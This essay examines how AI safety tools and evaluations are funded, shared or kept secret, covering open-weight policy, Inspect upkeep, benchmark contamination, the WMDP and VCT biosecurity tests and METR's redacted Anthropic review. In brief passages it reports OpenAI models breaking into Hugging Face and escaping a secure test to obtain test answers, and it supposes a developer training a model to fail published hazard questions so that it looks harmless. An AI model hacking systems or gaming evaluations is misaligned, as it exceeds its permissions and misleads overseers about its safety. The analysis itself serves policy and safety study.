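In July 2026, Washington was debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter on 24 July, signed by about 25 companies, arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI. Three days later, NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to share security tools.

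NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* ends by warning policymakers that blanket restrictions on open models would weaken defenders. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding such restrictions, because it sells the hardware that customers need to run their own models.

Its main evidence is a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was carried out by OpenAI models, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

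That is an advantage of open weights, but one incident cannot show that it outweighs the risk of misuse. AI companies could also give verified defenders a less restricted model, if they arrange it before the attack. The case for open safety tools does not depend on open weights, since people use free tools such as Inspect and Petri to test closed models.

The alliance's early contributions were mixed. NVIDIA released a new framework that makes agents easier to test and trace. Hugging Face contributed a safer file format for model parameters, which was already several years old. SpaceXAI contributed a coding agent, which is useful but hardly a safety tool. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that the alliance added security guidelines in August.

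Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign the letter or join the alliance at launch. Yet Anthropic is among the organisations working with NVIDIA's September platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies can therefore use the free tools without supporting the campaign, which limits how much political influence NVIDIA can gain by releasing them.

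### Standards, credibility and help from outsiders

UK AISI has no product to sell. *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models*, in Computing, reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman at the time, said when Inspect came out that cooperation on testing needed a shared approach. A common standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they can all run a test written for one group.

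Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives unusually clear evidence that releasing safety tools for free works. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software and found it painful to convert tests for partners who used something else. It expected the move to Inspect to take weeks, introduce new bugs and reduce its control over the design. After a three-month trial it switched anyway, because it wanted a common standard and expected Inspect's team to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

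The institute gained from this too. Apollo promised to contribute improvements, and outside groups have since written extensions for running tests on rented computers and analysing the results. But outside contributors need an income. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* reports that one programmer, with the help of a charitable grant, made 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects. He worked for seven months instead of the two he had planned, and Meridian Labs built one of its own packages on what he wrote.

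Reputation seems to have mattered more for Petri. A developer invites suspicion when it publishes a test on which its own models do well, even if the test is fair. Anthropic said it moved Petri to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. It gave up some control to gain credibility, which makes sense only if it expects good results or would rather know about bad ones.

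OpenAI presented its classifier as a preview and asked for feedback in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. In March 2026 it added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). It was facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers who had used ChatGPT, so it had reason both to show concern and to fix the problem, and the release may have served both purposes.

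Discord argued for sharing tools that protect users, saying they "shouldn't be a competitive advantage" (Columbia SIPA, *ROOST announces Coop and Osprey*). This is easier to say about a rules engine that Discord built for itself years ago than about a filter that makes one chatbot safer than another. Donating the engine cost Discord little because the software already existed, and Discord gets repairs and new features from other sites' engineers.

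There is little evidence that free tools help with recruitment. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers, and a widely used tool is good advertising for such a programme. At Inspect Evals, one engineer started as a volunteer in July 2024 and had a paid contract six months later. Neither case shows that an organisation released a tool to hire people.

### Warnings that only members receive

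Some safety information is too dangerous to publish but worth sharing quickly. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company needs to know before attackers do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats such as attempted break-ins, and dangerous capabilities.

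Forum members get the information free, and outsiders cannot get it. This restriction suits the most dangerous findings, but it excludes university groups and small developers, whose models may have the same flaws. Members also have some reason to withhold findings, since reporting a weakness in their own model reveals it to rivals, and reporting one that all models share saves rivals the work of finding it. Regular exchange weakens this incentive because members may stop sharing with a company that never contributes. Outsiders cannot check how much members share because the exchanges are private.

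The companies probably cooperate best when their commercial interests align. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by training on the models' answers. The three companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. Unlike the carmakers' pact of 1955, the agreement as announced doesn't require members to hand over their inventions or ask each other's permission to publish.

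### The European exemption for free tools

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, as high-risk. Under Article 25(4), the supplier of a tool or component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider and give it the information, access and help it needs to comply with the law. Suppliers who make their tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

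The exemption removes one cost of free release. If the builder in the worked example had to spend $100,000 on an agreement and support for each of the 14 other users, releasing the tool free would add $1.4 million to the $12 million already spent on it. The exemption saves the builder that $1.4 million, but nobody reimburses it for the $12 million.

The relief is also narrower than it looks. It matters for filters and for software like OpenShell, which can become part of a high-risk system, and much less for tools like Inspect, which test a system from outside. To qualify, OpenAI might have to argue that its classifier, a specialised version of a general-purpose model, is no longer general-purpose. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, suppliers who make money from a component should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. This includes suppliers who charge for technical support,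 one of the most common ways to finance free software.

The exemption also does not help the customer, because the provider of the high-risk system must still prove compliance and may prefer to buy a tool from a supplier who will sign an agreement. A free tool could therefore lose regulated customers unless its documentation is good enough to replace the supplier's help.

There is no sign that the exemption persuaded anyone to release the tools described here. Britain is not in the EU and released Inspect before the Act came into force. The other tools come from American organisations that gave different reasons for releasing them. The exemption's main effect is probably to stop the law from discouraging volunteers and non-profits who would have shared their tools anyway.

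### Who pays for upkeep

Like the systems from DARPA's contest, free tools become hard to use unless someone maintains them. Even a tool that governments rely on can get too little maintenance.

Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, describes a funding shortfall for the collection of tests that accompanies Inspect. Arcadia, a British non-profit, maintained the collection under a contract with UK AISI. Its users included METR, the research institute RAND and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. As the number of users grew, Arcadia asked for money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three. It got enough for 1.2 because of a tight budget and a new requirement to include sales tax.

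Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes promptly, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Users had already told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust some of the tests and checked them separately, so several organisations were doing the same work. Some tests had stopped running after an update to other software. Others had begun to behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse because an unnoticed fault in a safety test can make a dangerous model look safe.

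Arcadia asked for $50,000 to cover three months, and a few individuals who distribute donors' money provided it. One of them, Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and said that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. The collection has since grown from about 90 tests to more than 200, so it presumably needs more upkeep now.

The full budget was £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year, which is well within the range of a single grant from UK AISI's Alignment Project. Ten organisations that rely on the tests could cover it for £36,000 each, probably less than each would spend checking the tests on its own. But each, like the five developers, would be tempted to let the others pay.

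Donors funded ROOST in advance to do work that includes maintaining free safety tools. ROOST (2025) offers to help companies license, package and maintain the tools they release, and its *Coop 1.0* lists security work and structural repairs among the things ROOST paid for. The donors are mostly companies that run large online services, so they have a use for the tools and can afford to fund them, but a tool for studying catastrophic risk has fewer such users.

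Lack of upkeep is also a security risk. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC told IT Brew that people have often slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and asked how anyone can verify work done by unpaid contributors. He expects more projects to sign their code so that users can tell whether someone has tampered with it. A signature doesn't show that the original code was safe, so someone still has to read each change before accepting it. Arcadia was running out of money to do that work at Inspect Evals.

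## Tests kept secret: evaluations that lose value or do harm when published

More money for upkeep would not keep every free test useful, because publishing a test can ruin it. Models learn the published questions, so their scores become much less informative. A few tests also contain knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In both cases, requiring open release can leave the public less safe than limiting access to a few people.

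### When the model has already seen the questions

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, and a test that someone posts there may well be included. Researchers call this contamination. If a model would get a share $a$ of the questions right by itself, and has memorised the answers to a random share $m$ of them, it scores

$$a + m(1-a)$$

Suppose a model responds safely to 60% of the situations in a test, and then memorises the right response to half of all the situations. Its score rises to 80%, so its failure rate appears to have halved, but it responds to real users no more safely than before.

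On tests of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. The greater worry is that a developer could train its model to fail the published questions, so that it would look harmless but still answer similar questions outside the test.

As a simple precaution, test creators can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on one of those files. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, included such a marker, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Markers only work if developers look for them, and they don't help developers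 find questions that someone has copied into a forum without the marker.

A private test set gives better protection, and it can also show how much publication has damaged a public one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers led by the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems similar in difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths problems. They kept the new problems private and tested models on both sets. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the private problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. A user who saw only the public scores could not have told which models contamination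 had helped.

Private test questions can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and rely on the developer's promise not to train on them. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get the answers to a test.

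It also matters who owns the questions, because a test kept secret from the public can still be known to a company whose models it measures. The research group Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Its contributors learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI owned it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

### Two tests of dangerous knowledge

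The Center for AI Safety and the non-profit SecureBio helped to build two tests whose developers took opposite approaches to publication. For one, *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which had cost more than $200,000 to develop. They chose questions about knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. A model that does badly on them probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can.

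Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team had the whole set assessed against American export controls. This filtering removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private set.

They published the rest because they thought secret tests were holding back research on remedies, especially unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. Their own unlearning method cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

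The private questions let them check whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but with 122 questions, chance could hide a gap of several points. The private questions were also written by the same process as the public ones, so they are a weak check on dangers the writers did not think of.

Publication did let other researchers attack the unlearned models and test new methods. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues found that a little further training on unrelated material restored most of the knowledge that a later version of the method had suppressed, which developers who relied on unlearning needed to know. *ICCU* (2026) tested another approach to unlearning on a 3,668-question version of WMDP.

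WMDP's builders did not openly release the collection of biology papers they used to teach models what to forget. Anyone who wants it has to apply through CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants name their institutions and every collaborator who might see the papers, and promise not to share them with anyone else without permission. The terms resemble DuPont's for its mice, but they are clearer about who may see the material, which troubled Celera's users, because a scientist can list her students.

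The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more restricted. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed the questions, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, most with an image. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test.

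All the techniques in VCT are standard ones that laboratories use for beneficial work, and SecureBio left out some material it considered too hazardous. But the questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. A published answer key could teach that knowledge to a person, or to a model whose developer took no precautions. One could defend WMDP's release on the grounds that much of what it published was already easy to find. VCT deliberately excluded easily found information, so its makers had less reason to think publication harmless.

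SecureBio and its partners therefore restrict access to the questions. Large AI companies get them through the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic document quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. SecureBio's announcement did not explain who else might get the questions or on what terms, so university researchers could not tell from it whether they would qualify.

The test was still useful despite being restricted. The Center for AI Safety reported that xAI added safeguards to its models as a result of the VCT paper. Some comparison between companies also remained possible. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight tests, including VCT's text-only questions, and found that the best score on those questions had more than quadrupled since late 2022. However, Justen was an insider who had worked on WMDP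 while affiliated with MIT and SecureBio.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

Safety methods can also be dual-use because they help developers build more capable AI, as training on human ratings did.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. Giving AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't write as a formula is a central problem in safety, and the researchers wanted a way to do it.

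In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and its success drew a lot of money into AI.

Critics argue that this sped up the race to build powerful AI and left less time to make it safe. Christiano replied in 2023 that the research had still been worthwhile. He argued that the method was simple enough that others would soon have developed it, and that safety researchers needed it as a starting point for harder problems. The disagreement is mainly about how soon others would have developed it, which nobody can observe. Christiano had a personal stake in the answer, but his argument is strong for a method this simple, because secrecy probably wouldn't have delayed others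 for long.

Secrecy makes more sense for a method that rivals are unlikely to find soon and that adds much more to capability than to safety. Few safety methods clearly meet both conditions. A filter that blocks nerve-agent requests, for example, does not make the model more capable. Research on how models work internally is harder to classify, because a developer that understands why a model fails can use that knowledge to make it safer or only more capable.

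Developers can also use evaluations as targets. VCT's questions and answers would be good training material for a company that wanted its model to help virologists.

Unlearning has the opposite drawback of removing useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need. The researchers suggested that companies offer the public a model without the dangerous knowledge and give approved specialists the full version.

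### The evidence METR could not publish

The most important recent case of secrecy concerned the pace of AI research. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's work. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

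Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR begins the report by explaining that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

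Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, which were unflattering to a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speedup and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next year.

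The public has to take much of this on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts should see such evidence because they might interpret it differently. METR also admits, in a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers of the public version may know no more than METR did at an early stage.

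Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that it would be wrong to explain exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

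Both reasons are plausible. Publishing information that would speed up a rival would also make Anthropic lose its lead, so a company that cared only about profit would have redacted much the same passages. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about Anthropic's motives from the redactions. A better test is whether the company shows the material to people who can't use it to compete, such as government officials. thezvi, who would have liked fewer redactions, suggests that Congress should demand the full report of about 100 pages.

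Earlier reviews were easier to defend. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risks to be justified on balance. Reviewing a later report, METR (2026) checked all five redactions and found that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but one of the four contained none and was merely commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. These corrections are small, but they show that an independent reader can catch an inexact label.

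The public version of a risk report can also mislead readers when it differs from the private one. KSL reported that METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this without seeing the private evidence.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot repeat a result without the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a new model among the best on VCT, but its developer used only the 107 text questions from a 279-question version. The model's score is not fairly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the original 322 questions, and readers without access to the test cannot rerun both models on the same set.

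Mistakes in a secret test also last longer. SecureBio noticed a few questions in VCT on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Only people with access to the test can look at those questions and argue about who was right, whereas any virologist could if it were public.

Companies that can't see each other's tests are also likely to build similar ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only results that outsiders could interpret clearly, usually because they could at least look at sample questions. For the rest, the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to interpret the scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three companies each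 paid for nearly the same trial or all overlooked the same danger.

### Ways to share part of a test

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Does it prevent contamination? | Does it contain dangerous knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Approved researchers can repeat the test | Partly, since every copy can leak | Yes, if the owner checks applicants |
| Delayed release | Everything, but late | Yes, if new questions replace the old ones | No |
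| Publishing the method without the questions | How the owner built and scored the test | Yes | Mostly |
| Independent custodian | Scores for many models from one source | Yes, unless developers keep the prompts | Yes, if the custodian is secure |

Trusted access suits dangerous biology best. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argued that legitimate researchers should have access to data on viruses, but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously. The same argument applies equally to tests. Checking applicants takes staff time, though the application form for WMDP's papers includes an instruction to send an email if nothing has arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that the check is short. A test's owner may also turn away a critic, as a company might when it chooses who may test its models, so applicants need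 written criteria and someone else to appeal to.

Delayed release works for information that goes out of date, but not for a dangerous laboratory technique, which is still dangerous after five years. The owner of a private test could publish a quarter of the questions each year and write new ones to replace them. Outsiders could then check the old questions for errors, and a sudden gap between models' scores on the old and new questions would reveal contamination. Mozilla's scanner team similarly sells early access to attacks and publishes them later.

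Anthropic's redacted evidence is a good candidate for delayed publication. If methods for speeding up AI research lose most of their value within a year or two, as many training methods do, Anthropic could promise to publish the evidence after that. A developer several years behind might still learn something from it, so METR could review each passage before its release. A company that redacted only for safety or short-term advantage would lose little by agreeing to this.

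The owner of a secret test should at least publish its method. VCT's makers disclosed how they recruited experts, reviewed questions and measured human performance, so another group could build its own version and see whether it got similar results. This would cost about as much as the original, but it would be a stronger check than rerunning the same questions because it would also expose any bias in how the first group chose them.

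A custodian holds the questions, runs them on everyone's models and publishes the scores. SecureBio comes close to this with a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models, so people can follow the trend without seeing the questions. But a custodian depends on developers for access and has to protect secrets that would interest thieves and foreign governments. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

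These arrangements work better together. A custodian could run the test, publish its method and any old questions that are safe to release, retire those questions, and let approved researchers examine the others. If a prize depends on test scores, the custodian should also be independent of the sponsor and the contestants.

### Who pays for new questions

Even a test kept secret loses value as some questions leak and others become too easy for newer models, so someone has to keep paying for new tests. Almost as soon as VCT became public, the best model had beaten most of the experts who took it. SecureBio has since built tests in which AI agents carry out whole tasks.

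Secrecy saves money only if it makes a test last long enough. Suppose a test costs $C$ to build and lasts $T_p$ years if its owner publishes it or $T_s$ years if it stays secret, and guarding it costs $k$ a year. Secrecy is cheaper if

$$\frac{C}{T_p} - \frac{C}{T_s} > k$$

If a test costs $200,000, roughly what WMDP did, and lasts one year in public or four in secret, secrecy saves $150,000 a year in replacements, which might pay for one security-minded employee. Since a published test also reaches far more people, the owner might do better to publish it and write a new one each year, unless the questions are dangerous. For a $2 million test with the same lifespans, secrecy saves $1.5 million a year, and guarding the test is well worth the effort.

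Customers are unlikely to cover these costs. Arrow's problem with selling information is worse here because the seller has to keep the questions secret. The developers who know most about the subject may also prefer an easy test. So far, governments and donors have paid for much of this work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists a contract with the US government's CAISI and a share of a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which it also needs for its research.

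That money makes METR less dependent on the companies it assesses, but donors can stop giving and government contracts end. The companies could share the cost through a fund they do not control. If ten developers each paid $100,000 a year regardless of their results, the fund could pay for five new tests a year, each costing as much as WMDP. Each developer would still be tempted to let the other nine pay, so a government that wants a reliable supply would have to make the fee compulsory or pay for the tests itself.
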